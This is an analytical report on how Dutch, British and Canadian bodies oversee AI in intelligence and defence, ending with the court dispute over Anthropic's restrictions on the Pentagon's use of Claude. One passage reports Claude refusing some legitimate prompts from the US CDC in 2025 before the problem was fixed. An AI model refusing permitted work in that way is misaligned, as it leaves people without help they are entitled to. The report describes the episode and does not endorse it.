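A service first asks its minister for permission. If the minister agrees, the TIB checks whether the intrusion is necessary, proportionate to its aim and as targeted as possible, and whether any less intrusive option would work. It also checks whether the request meets the act's formal requirements. If the TIB finds the permission unlawful, the service cannot go ahead. Permission usually lasts three months, and each renewal goes through the same steps. Britain's judicial commissioners have a similar role.

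In its annual report for 2025, the TIB counted 4,615 requests, or about 89 a week. It refused 206 of them (4.5%), up from 3.6% the year before. After nearly 70% of these refusals, the service submitted a revised request, for example one aimed at fewer people, and the TIB approved it. That left about 60 operations that the TIB blocked or the services gave up, roughly one a week.

A low refusal rate does not show whether the TIB is strict or lenient, because services that expect a refusal may not submit weak requests. The reasons for the refusals are more informative. More than half involved proportionality. The services often wanted to hack or tap "non-targets", people or companies that pose no threat themselves but may hold information about someone who does. The TIB sometimes allows this, but less often than the services would like. Other refusals resulted from carelessness, such as missing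 information. The TIB partly attributes this carelessness to weaker internal legal checks at the AIVD.

### Inspection inside the services' systems

The CTIVD's investigators have direct access to all relevant information and systems, according to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), so they do not depend on what a service chooses to put in a request. Staff of the services must answer their questions, under oath if necessary, and the CTIVD can hire outside experts. It chooses its own subjects, and either house of parliament can suggest others.

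The CTIVD judges whether the services act lawfully, not whether their work is effective, so it would not normally assess whether a model finds more spies than an analyst. But the 2017 act requires careful data processing, which includes keeping data accurate and up to date, so a model's mistakes can become a legal matter. The CTIVD publishes as much of its findings as secrecy allows and gives the rest to a parliamentary committee. Most of its findings are advisory.

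### How Dutch law treats automated analysis

The 2017 act has no general approval step for AI. Article 60 lets the services compare datasets automatically, search them using profiles and look for patterns, but forbids them to act against a person based solely on the results. Article 24 makes the heads of the services responsible for the quality of data processing, including the algorithms and models. The rules are stricter for bulk interception, in which a service collects large streams of communications, mostly from people it is not investigating. Under article 50, a service needs permission from the minister and the TIB before it analyses intercepted metadata (data about a message other than its content) to identify people or organisations.

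For other data, the TIB's involvement depends on how a service obtained the data, rather than on what a model will do with it. Suppose the AIVD trains a model to pick out travellers whose routes resemble those of people who joined Islamic State. The services hold airline passenger records, which airlines must share with the Royal Marechaussee, a military police force. A service that gets data from another government body uses a general power that does not require the TIB's approval. The AIVD could therefore run the model on millions of journeys without asking the TIB. An analyst would have to check a match before the service acted on it, but article 60 does not specify how thoroughly.

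The AIVD would need the TIB's approval to hack an airline for the same records. But the TIB would judge the plan in the request, perhaps a year before anyone built the model.

The CTIVD is therefore mainly responsible for overseeing models. Between January and March 2019, it did a baseline study of automated analysis under article 60 to estimate where the services were most likely to break the law. It later checked a sample of such analyses for its *Voortgangsrapportage III*, a progress report on the act. In September 2025, the CTIVD announced an exploratory study of AI and automated analysis at both services. The study is meant to map how the services use these techniques and estimate the risks to citizens' rights, so that the CTIVD can decide whether to investigate the legality of those uses. The CTIVD does not appear to have published the results yet.

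### The 2026 investigation of bulk datasets

The best recent evidence is about the data that such models use. The CTIVD's *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026) examined how the services handle bulk datasets. These are large collections of data, some with millions of rows, mostly about people and organisations that the services are not investigating and never will investigate.

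Investigators searched the services' systems directly, read internal policies and permission requests, and interviewed staff. They then sampled datasets, concentrating on risky ones, and checked how the services had handled them at each stage from technical preparation to deletion. They also examined logs of who had used the data.

They concluded that several important safeguards were inadequate. In a number of cases, staff had access to restricted datasets without valid authorisation, which was unlawful. The services had discovered and reported most of these incidents themselves, but the logs were too limited to rule out others. The logs recorded who had searched which data but could not reliably show whether that person had been authorised at the time, because the rules changed and staff moved between departments.

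The finding most relevant to AI concerns datasets used for "support", which includes improving models and software. The services had exempted these datasets from the rules on access, data reduction and retention. The CTIVD found this unlawful because the law makes no such exception. The services replied that the datasets contained mostly technical data and very little personal data. The CTIVD accepted that limiting access to a small, separate group of staff was a reasonable safeguard in practice, and recommended that a new law set out when and under what conditions support use is allowed. Its recommendations do not address the risk that a model will retain what it learned from personal records after the service has deleted them.

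The investigators found no sign of improper algorithms in their sample. This is weak evidence about AI, because the datasets they examined closely contained identifying details that analysts looked up one at a time, for example to match a phone number to a name. A model that searches a whole dataset for suspicious patterns would be a harder test.

The investigation also found that datasets the services buy, or receive from informants and foreign partners, are more often sensitive than those they obtain by hacking or with other special powers. Yet the law sets stricter rules for the second group, with a fixed time limit and binding supervision. The CTIVD recommended basing the rules on how far the use of a dataset intrudes on people's rights. That would suit the travel model, since its effect on passengers is the same however the AIVD got the records.

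The CTIVD made 13 recommendations. During the investigation, the MIVD destroyed datasets that it had kept without a valid end date, and both services began consolidating scattered data. They are also building software that ties access to the dates of each permission, and they plan to improve their logs.

A month later, the CTIVD published *Filteren uit een ongerichte stroom gegevens* (2026), which examined how the services filter data from bulk interception. The CTIVD found that their filtering rules help reduce the amount of data. The study is the first of three on bulk interception, according to the AIVD's memo to the interior minister, *Beslisnota beleidsreactie op CTIVD-rapport nr. 85 over de toepassing van het filterkader* (2026).

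### Supervision during an operation

The services complained that prior approval did not suit fast cyber operations. A foreign hacking group could switch servers while a new request was still going through the minister and the TIB. If a group moved every ten days and each approval took seven, the service could watch it on only three days in ten. The services also objected to having to describe the technical risks of a hack before they had seen inside the target's system.

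A temporary act, in force since 1 July 2024, relaxed several of these requirements. It mainly covers investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes, such as Russia and China. In these cases the head of a service can permit staff to explore a computer system without the TIB's approval. When a target changes its phone or server, the service can add the new one to an existing permission and notify the CTIVD. The act also lets the minister extend, by a year at a time, the 18-month limit on data obtained with special powers.

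In exchange, the CTIVD gained binding powers over these steps. It can stop the unlawful use of a power and have the data destroyed. The minister can appeal the CTIVD's binding decisions, and the TIB's decisions under the temporary act, to the Council of State, the highest general administrative court. While the act loosened prior control, it also gave the TIB a legal basis for reviewing real-time collection of data about people's communications, such as whom they call.

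The TIB's figures are evidence against part of the services' complaint. In 2025 the TIB decided about 96% of requests within a week of the minister's permission. In an emergency, a service can start as soon as the minister gives oral permission, and the TIB reviews the case afterwards. The services used this procedure for 2.9% of requests. Only 70 requests, or 1.5%, relied on the temporary act. The TIB reported that the act had slowed some operations because the TIB's decisions must now withstand an appeal.

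These figures do not disprove the complaint. Steps that no longer need the TIB's approval do not appear in its count of requests, and a week is a long wait when a target is moving. But supervision during an operation can come too late. If a hack crashes a server that a hospital also uses, an order to stop does not undo the crash, and destroying data does not make analysts forget what they have read. Bert Hubert, then the TIB's technical expert, resigned in 2022 to protest a draft of the act that would remove much of the prior check on technical risks.

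AI systems need both prior approval and later review. Only prior approval can prevent harm from a model's first use, but it cannot catch faults that updates introduce afterwards.

### Plans for a single Dutch supervisor

The TIB and the CTIVD want one body to do both jobs, with binding powers from the first request to the deletion of the data. The government intends to create a single body through a new intelligence act, and that body would also handle complaints and reports of misconduct. The coalition agreement of 30 January 2026 promised to speed up the work, but the TIB still did not expect the new act until the summer of 2028 and wrote that the details of the future system were unclear. The temporary act is meant to last four years, so a delay to the new act could leave a gap unless parliament extends the temporary one.

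In December 2025, ministers sent parliament *Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet* (2025), a first review of the temporary act. The TIB thought it was too early to assess the act fully because the services had used it so little.

A merged body would know more about each operation than either supervisor does now. But it would inspect operations it had approved, and might be slow to admit that an approval was a mistake. Separate teams for approval and inspection would reduce that risk.

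### Canada's review across departments

The Dutch supervisors cover the country's two intelligence services. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), set up in 2019, can review national security and intelligence work in any federal department. Earlier Canadian review bodies each dealt with a single agency and could not easily follow information between agencies. If the police, the border agency and an intelligence service all used the same face-matching model, NSIRA could compare how each tests it and what each does with a match.

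NSIRA can see almost anything a department holds, however highly classified. The main exception is cabinet confidences, the records of ministers' private deliberations. But NSIRA can only make findings and recommendations. If it believes an activity may have broken the law, it must report this to the responsible minister, who must send the report to the attorney general. The activity can continue in the meantime. Canada also has some binding review, because a separate official, the Intelligence Commissioner, must approve certain ministerial authorisations before agencies can act on them.

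NSIRA's *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025) examines how agencies use and govern AI in intelligence and other security work. The review was still in progress in December 2025, and NSIRA does not appear to have published any findings since.

A review by Canada's NSIRA could go deeper than GAO's 2026 audit of the Pentagon, which relied heavily on officials' own descriptions of ten use cases. NSIRA has the right to check such descriptions against classified records. If it finds a dangerous system, however, it will have to persuade the department to switch the system off.

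### Binding power, access and technical skill

A supervisor with binding power can change a service's decision without formally using that power. In one case under the temporary act, a Dutch service asked to keep a bulk dataset beyond its original time limit. The CTIVD told the service that it saw grounds to use its binding power, and the service withdrew the request. By June 2026, the CTIVD had never formally overruled an extension.

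The CTIVD had less success where it could only advise. It concluded that the services had no adequate legal basis for their lasting cybersecurity partnerships with private companies, and judged some of them unlawful. It told the heads of the services in December 2023 and the ministers in April 2024. The ministers disagreed, so in February 2025 it wrote to parliament. By the end of 2025 the services were still drafting rules for the partnerships. The two cases fit the view that services respond faster to a supervisor who can stop them, but they are not a fair test, because giving up one dataset is much easier than ending a partnership.

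A binding decision also needs correct facts. In May 2025 the Council of State annulled one of the TIB's refusals after the defence minister appealed. The TIB had misunderstood how far the permission extended and how the MIVD planned to reduce the data it collected. The TIB can ask questions and request presentations, but it works mainly from written requests. An inspector with direct access to the systems might have noticed the misunderstanding sooner. Even direct access has limits, as the CTIVD found when it could not tell from the logs who had been authorised to see a dataset.

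Technical skill helps reviewers notice what a request leaves out. One of the TIB's three members must be a technical expert, and its staff includes technical advisers. In 2025 it refused an MIVD hacking request that did not describe the specific technical risks, because the TIB already knew of some that the MIVD could have included. A panel of judges alone could easily have missed this. Reviewers also need technical knowledge to assess a request to use an AI model, for example to ask why it was not tested on images taken at night.

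Such expertise is scarce. At the end of 2025, the TIB had 17 people and a budget of €2.15 million. The CTIVD's binding supervision of hacking began only in October 2025, 15 months after the temporary act took effect. The CTIVD told parliament that a supervisor needs enough money, staff, computer systems and secure premises to do this work. Decisions on keeping a dataset come up yearly, but models change far more often, so they will add to the workload.

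## Britain's risk approvals in defence and judicial commissioners in intelligence

Like the Dutch services, British intelligence agencies need independent approval before they hack or intercept communications, and senior judges approve their warrants under a 2016 act. The British armed forces do not need independent approval before they use AI, as the Ministry of Defence approves its own AI projects under an internal directive.

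### How the Ministry of Defence rates a project

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, covers AI that the ministry develops or buys for a defence need. That includes software that recognises objects in surveillance images, tools that suggest plans to commanders, and language models in personnel systems. The directive excludes predictive text, and ordinary office tools when their output carries little risk. A team that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it, but must assess and manage the extra risk. The directive does not name an official who must approve each exception.

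Every use case gets an overall ethical risk rating, which combines how serious a harm could be with how likely it is. The rating determines who must approve the project:

- **Critical or severe:** the second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or ministers in exceptional cases. The directive's layout suggests, without quite settling, that severe projects go as high as critical ones.
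- **Major:** a body that acts for the whole of defence, such as the committee that approves large investments.
- **Moderate or minor:** the part of the ministry that runs the project, such as the Army, which can delegate the decision further down.

A cheap project can therefore reach a minister because of its ethical risk alone. But outsiders cannot tell why a project is rated severe rather than major. According to *Supporting Resources*, a page for users of a set of defence AI ethics cards, the method is in Part 2 of JSP 936, a risk assessment toolkit that is not public. A companion page, *The UK's AI Principles*, mentions a five-question primer in Part 2 and a growing library of past cases. The library may also be closed to the public.

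The rating measures residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards are "in place and working as intended". This is reasonable, because the approver needs to know how dangerous the finished system will be. But a team that overestimates its safeguards will get a lower rating than it should, and therefore a more junior approver. If tired analysts then catch fewer wrong targets than the team expected, the official who accepted the risk may have been too junior to accept the actual risk.

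### A targeting tool from proposal to service

Suppose the Army wants a tool that searches drone video and proposes targets to a brigade headquarters. The supplier plans to train it partly on footage from Ukraine. Britain gained access to Ukrainian battlefield data for this purpose in August 2026 (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026, *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*).

The project team starts with an ethical risk assessment. The team must identify everyone the tool could affect, including civilians and the people it might target, and take legal advice. It should also record why AI is a better choice than existing methods. The team rates the residual risk as severe, because a mistake that an analyst misses could kill a family. It must then refer the project to the ministry's AI policy unit, and the second permanent under-secretary decides whether the project goes ahead.

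The official in charge of the project must also inform the Army's Responsible AI Senior Officer, a post that each main part of the ministry must fill. This officer ensures that the Army has suitable checks, training and lines of responsibility, but does not test or certify the tool. Because some of the data is foreign, the officer or a delegate must be satisfied that it meets British policy. That could be difficult if nobody can establish who labelled the Ukrainian footage or how carefully.

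During development, the team must keep separate data for training, testing and verification, and a separate group uses the verification data to check the finished model. The tests must include unusual cases and show that the tool behaves safely in conditions it was not designed for. A large project should also have an ethics manager, who may hold another job in the same organisation, and an independent check on ethics. The Army could go without either, because JSP 936 uses "should" for good practice and "must" for compulsory steps.

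Once the tool is in service, the Army must monitor its performance and surroundings. After each update, testers must check old abilities as well as new ones. Updates do not automatically go back to the second permanent under-secretary. The team repeats the risk assessment only if material changes to the project's scope or outputs suggest that the overall risk has changed. This leaves much the same room for judgment as the American rule on substantial changes to autonomous weapons. If the tool starts to behave outside acceptable limits, the Army must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

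Every year the Army's executive board sends the second permanent under-secretary a statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by evidence that an auditor could check. The under-secretary usually also approves the riskiest projects, so the same person approves them and judges whether the Army's safeguards are working.

### What is public about the system in practice

The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (October 2025) summarised the first yearly statements. Seventeen organisations, including the Army and the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters, had appointed a responsible officer. The ministry described its progress as "at a formative stage". More than half the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and a minority were not yet using AI. All the statements cited a shortage of qualified people, which the ministry called the most significant problem. Some organisations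 also wanted more consistent contract terms for suppliers.

The ministry concluded that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity. Readers cannot check this, because the summary does not give the number of projects at each rating, or how many the approvers refused or halted. In the summary, the ministry promises to act on the report's recommendations but does not list them. No edition for 2026 is known to be public. JSP 936 was due for review by November 2026, two years after publication, and there is no sign yet of a revised version.

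Some outsiders see the ministry's internal work on AI through its AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which was set up in 2021 and had met ten times by October 2025. Its members include academics, industry experts and critics of military AI. The panel has reviewed draft policies and real cases, but it only advises and does not approve projects. *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) records that the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency briefed members on how they were applying the directive before its publication.

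In November 2026, the Ministry of Defence said in response to a freedom of information request that it does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what AI produces (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). JSP 936 requires anyone who uses AI to make a document to say so in the document. The ministry is not necessarily breaking this rule, because staff may mostly be using office tools that the directive excludes. The response is also weak evidence about weapons projects, which leave far more records than policy papers do.

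Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more transparency about how the ministry implements its policies. On paper, JSP 936 already requires a good deal of testing, so their case for transparency is stronger. Transparency will matter more as the workload grows. The government's investment plan allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030, and each new use of AI in them will need a rating.

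Parliament has pressed the ministry on definitions and skills. In 2023 a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems asked the government to adopt an operational definition of autonomous weapons and to ensure human control throughout a system's life. JSP 936, issued a year later, requires "meaningful human control" and describes autonomous systems generally, but does not define an autonomous weapon. A later House of Commons inquiry examined AI capacity and expertise in defence, the area in which the ministry's own officers report the worst shortage.

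### Warrants for the intelligence agencies

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 governs interception, hacking and the bulk collection of data by MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. For the most intrusive powers, an agency applies to a minister for a warrant. If the minister agrees, a judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, reviews the minister's conclusion that the intrusion is necessary and proportionate. The warrant normally takes effect only if the commissioner approves it. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the system, to decide. In an urgent case the agency can start at once, and a commissioner must rule within three working days.

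The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) also inspects how agencies and other bodies use their powers. It covers more than 600 public authorities, according to a prime minister's statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). Its inspectors mostly make recommendations, whereas the Dutch supervisor can halt some operations already under way. But a British agency that ignores IPCO's recommendations will need a commissioner's approval again to renew a warrant.

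As in the Netherlands, approval covers the intrusion, not an AI system, and an agency may later use a new model on lawfully collected data. Whether that requires another warrant depends on the legal power used and the data involved, not on how well the model works.

### When an AI-assisted intrusion is proportionate

The *Policy Documents* page of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) lists two concerns about AI: whether it increases the number of people that authorities can investigate, and whether it changes the intrusion on privacy, including "collateral" intrusion on people who are not targets. Inspectors base their questions on these concerns.

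The two can conflict. Suppose analysts searching for a terrorist network examine 40 accounts and find ten real suspects, so they intrude on 30 innocent people. A model then scores a million accounts and flags 500, of which 20 belong to real suspects. It finds twice as many suspects but intrudes on 480 innocent people, or 24 for each suspect instead of three. If analysts opened only the 40 accounts with the highest scores and 16 belonged to real suspects, they would find six more suspects than with the old method and intrude on 24 innocent people instead of 30, not counting the intrusion from the scoring itself. To tell these cases apart, a commissioner needs to know the test results and the cut-off score, not only that the agency uses AI.

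The Technology Advisory Panel, which advises the commissioners, published a guide to such questions, the AI Proportionality Assessment Aid, on 17 April 2025. It covers four stages of a data-driven model: concept, development, application and the exploitation of results. UKAuthority's *new framework published for use of ai as part of investigatory powers* describes some of the questions. At the concept stage, an agency should ask whether AI is necessary and appropriate for the purpose, what biases and constraints it has, and what the policy is for retraining and testing it. During development, the agency should ask how sensitive the data is, how much of it is needed, whether people will inspect it, and whether it is biased or corrupted.

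For the model that scores accounts, these questions would reveal intrusions on privacy that occur before the agency flags anyone. For example, engineers may have read thousands of private messages to label the training data. A smaller training set would reduce that intrusion, but it might also make the model less accurate and lead the agency to flag more innocent people.

The guide has no legal force. When IPCO (2025) announced it, IPCO explained that it does not replace the act's proportionality test. The panel's advice also "cannot constrain any decision of the Judicial Commissioners", according to IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel* page. The panel made the same point in its earlier advice on data analytics, *Proportionality Guidelines* (2022): "Guidelines are guidelines not tramlines." A commissioner could still refuse a warrant if an agency had no good answer to one of the panel's questions,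 so the guide may have more influence in practice than its legal status suggests.

Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* reported that the panel had only six experts, led by the computer scientist Muffy Calder, and asked whether they were a match for the three agencies. In IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2024 Annual Report*, the commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, raised a similar concern about the whole office, warning of rising applications, constrained resources and a growing need for technical expertise as it extends its oversight of AI.

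### The annual report for 2025

The latest annual report, published on 29 October 2026, describes how GCHQ wrongly linked several members of the public to terrorism. GCHQ uses communications data to find previously unknown suspects, but one internet application worked in an unusual way that made the method unreliable. On five occasions, officers stopped people at ports or airports, detained them, copied their devices and took their biometrics. The office accepted that GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem and had acted as soon as it knew, according to Martin (2026), in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices*.

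Martin's account does not mention AI, but a model trained to find suspects in the same data could fail in the same way, and approving a warrant would not prevent that. A judge can decide that searching communications data for terrorists is proportionate without learning that one application breaks the method. Technical tests might have revealed the fault if they had included that application.

The report also criticised GCHQ for losing track of what it estimates to be thousands of storage devices, some of which may hold intercepted data. The commissioner's office had raised the underlying problems several years earlier. GCHQ says it has now acted on all the recommendations. The delay still counts against advisory inspection, because keeping track of storage devices is much simpler than keeping track of AI models.

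Security Minister Dan Jarvis defended the powers in November as necessary for public safety, and cited more than 350,000 targeted-data authorisations in 2025. The annual report counted four errors that met its definition of serious, according to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026). That count includes only the serious errors that someone noticed, so dividing it by the number of authorisations could make the error rate look too low.

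### Why the two halves differ

No known public document gives the government's reasons for having outsiders approve intelligence intrusions but not military AI. JSP 936 comes closest. It tells defence organisations to adapt their "existing, robust governance structures" instead of duplicating them, on the grounds that the Ministry of Defence already knows how to manage the risks of new technology. The ministry added in 2025 that handling risks at the lowest appropriate level balances safeguards with speed.

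Some of the difference makes sense. People under secret surveillance cannot object to it, so a judge has to consider their interests for them, and judges are used to weighing necessity against privacy. Few judges could say whether a target recogniser had passed enough tests, and a commander under fire could not wait for a commissioner's approval. The need for speed is a reason not to have outsiders approve each strike, but it does not explain why no outsider has to examine the targeting tool in the months before the Army fields it.

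Critics find fault with the intelligence half too. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in November 2026, argues that the 2016 act leaves "serious gaps" on AI and that the agencies can escape parts of data protection, human rights and equality law. The group wants outright bans on some uses, especially automated decisions. Its companion article of the same name concludes that the agencies use AI with "few guardrails or consequences". That goes too far, because judges can refuse warrants, and the group acknowledges that it relied on limited public information and on assumptions about what the agencies do. Its legal argument is stronger, because the commissioners have binding power over the intrusion but not over the accuracy of the model.

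An error can also pass from intelligence to defence. Suppose GCHQ uses a model to identify speakers in intercepted calls. The model confuses two men with similar voices, and GCHQ sends the wrong name and location to an Army headquarters. A commissioner had approved the interception, and the ministry had approved the Army's targeting tool, which worked correctly. Neither approval required an outsider to ask how often the voice model confuses two people.

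Parliament may struggle to follow such a case from end to end. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that no single body co-ordinates AI regulation in Britain, though its inquiry was about AI in general. The Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see secret material, is better placed to question the agencies. But in its *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025), the committee complained of the "long-standing inadequacy" of its own governance, resources and remit, while welcoming the first signs that the government would address them.

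## Commercial AI models on classified networks

Most military systems start from a government's own requirements. But by the time an agency considers a frontier model for classified work, a company has already chosen the training data and decided what the model should refuse, so reviewers must judge a system that their government did not design.

### How a model reaches a secret network

The fullest public account of the process is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit over Anthropic's Claude model. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, versions of Claude for national security customers. Anthropic gives each model to the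 Pentagon or one of the Pentagon's main contractors, which run it on their own platforms.

After that, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, change the model or switch it off. The model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software, so improving it means training a replacement. The Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new model before anyone uses it in operations. These details come largely from Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut.

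This arrangement helps reviewers because the model in use is the one that testers examined. But its replacement may behave differently. Agencies also use one model for many jobs. Anthropic's terms, for example, allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. A model that translates intercepted messages well may be poor at judging whether they reveal a threat.

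Using several suppliers, as NSPM-11 requires, makes agencies less dependent on any one company but adds to the testing. For example, if an agency used models from three suppliers for each of 20 tasks, and each supplier replaced its model four times a year, the agency would have 240 combinations to test annually (3 × 20 × 4). Testers could reuse many of their questions, but each task would still need someone who can recognise a wrong answer.

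The company's choices about refusals can also surprise a customer. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and the court found nothing to suggest that the agency suspected malice or negligence. Refusals are easy to notice, but slightly worse answers on certain subjects could go undetected for months.

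### The dispute over two restrictions

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

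The company defended the two restrictions on different grounds. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, a claim that tests could check. On surveillance, it argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that existing law was not written to address. This is an argument about what the law should be, so testing cannot settle it.

The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. Michael wrote that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operational decisions. He later said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage restrictions.

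Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identified it as the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the department took action against Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

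On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, and the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. Yet on 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

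### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic went to two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. A 2010 law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The broader Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers manipulation by "any person".

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for criticising it, denied it a fair process and misapplied the 2010 law. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and it argued mainly that it did not trust the company. Lin also noted that the Pentagon had not explained in its records why its own tests would miss the hidden biases that Michael feared.

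The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

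Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority that a supplier can count as a risk without a bad motive because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority found it did not matter that Anthropic had no kill switch, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority also concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

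Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in the 2018 law as covering only deliberate subversion and deception, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings are compatible, since the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain, but Lin found the wider bans unlawful. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The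 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). No decision on the request was known by early December.

The majority's reasoning creates a difficulty for the Pentagon because it also applies to Anthropic's competitors. At the May hearing, Katsas pointed to the concern that "the model is unpredictable", as reported in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). But every frontier model is opaque, and if tests cannot establish how a new one will behave, excluding one company does not remove that risk.

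The remaining issue is trust. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". A military customer has good reason to avoid a supplier that might add conditions during a war, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose a different one. It is harder to say whether the Pentagon also needed to exclude Claude from its contractors' work. The majority thought a complete exclusion was reasonable because checking every contractor's use would be slow and uncertain.

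### What NSPM-11 requires of suppliers

Three months after Hegseth's designation, the White House set rules for suppliers to all national security agencies. Section 2(c) of NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" a system on which forces depend. According to Lin's findings, Claude Gov already met much of this standard because Anthropic could not access a deployed model.

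An agency can use a hash, a short code calculated from a file, to check whether a model has been changed without approval. If testers record the hash of the model they approve, a later change to even one of the model's billions of numbers will almost certainly produce a different hash. But the agency can't use the hash to find out what the company trained into the model before delivery.

It is less clear whether a usage restriction would break the rule. A company has little ability to prevent a use through a contract term it cannot enforce. Training the model to refuse a use does prevent it, though an agency could knowingly approve the refusal. NSPM-11 does not mention usage restrictions, so the answer may depend on how agencies write their contracts. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicts that the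 memorandum's policies will become contract requirements.

Section 3(b) requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The rule also covers subcontractors. The White House did not define what counts as a pattern or give companies a right to respond before an agency acts. An agency can keep such a supplier under a waiver of up to a year, for example to carry out an operation or test a model. The agency head must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum does not require a report to Congress.

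The same policies ban unlawful surveillance, so in principle an agency should also drop a company that repeatedly helps with it. But agencies will probably apply the rule more often to companies that refuse requests. Officials notice a refusal at once, while officials who had asked for unlawful help would not want to report the company that provided it.

### Who should decide what the model may do

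Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. The democratic argument for his position is serious. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can dismiss a company's chief executive. A company may also change its limits when its owners or commercial interests change. If one supplier can refuse to help with surveillance, another can refuse to help defend an ally. Amodei accepted part of this argument, writing that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

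Secrecy is the main reason to want limits set by the supplier anyway. When government lawyers decide in secret what is lawful, and the people affected never find out, permission for "all lawful uses" covers whatever those lawyers approve. NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads answerable for lawful use, but they are inside the same chain of command. A supplier is one of the few outsiders with a say before secret use begins. Its engineers may also know of weaknesses in the model that the agency has not found.

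A supplier can't easily monitor how an agency uses its model. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and the one operation it is known to have asked about came up in a conversation with a contractor. An agency could probably have broken its contract without Anthropic finding out. Competition also weakens contractual limits. Hegseth said that the Pentagon's many other suppliers had never raised these concerns.

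The restriction on autonomous warfare is easiest to defend as a technical warning about what the model can safely do. The Pentagon could test that warning and, if it proved wrong, ask Anthropic to drop the restriction. The surveillance restriction covers a matter that Congress could settle for every agency and supplier at once. Until it does, a company's refusal is a weak limit but may be the only one of its kind.

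### What an auditor needs to see

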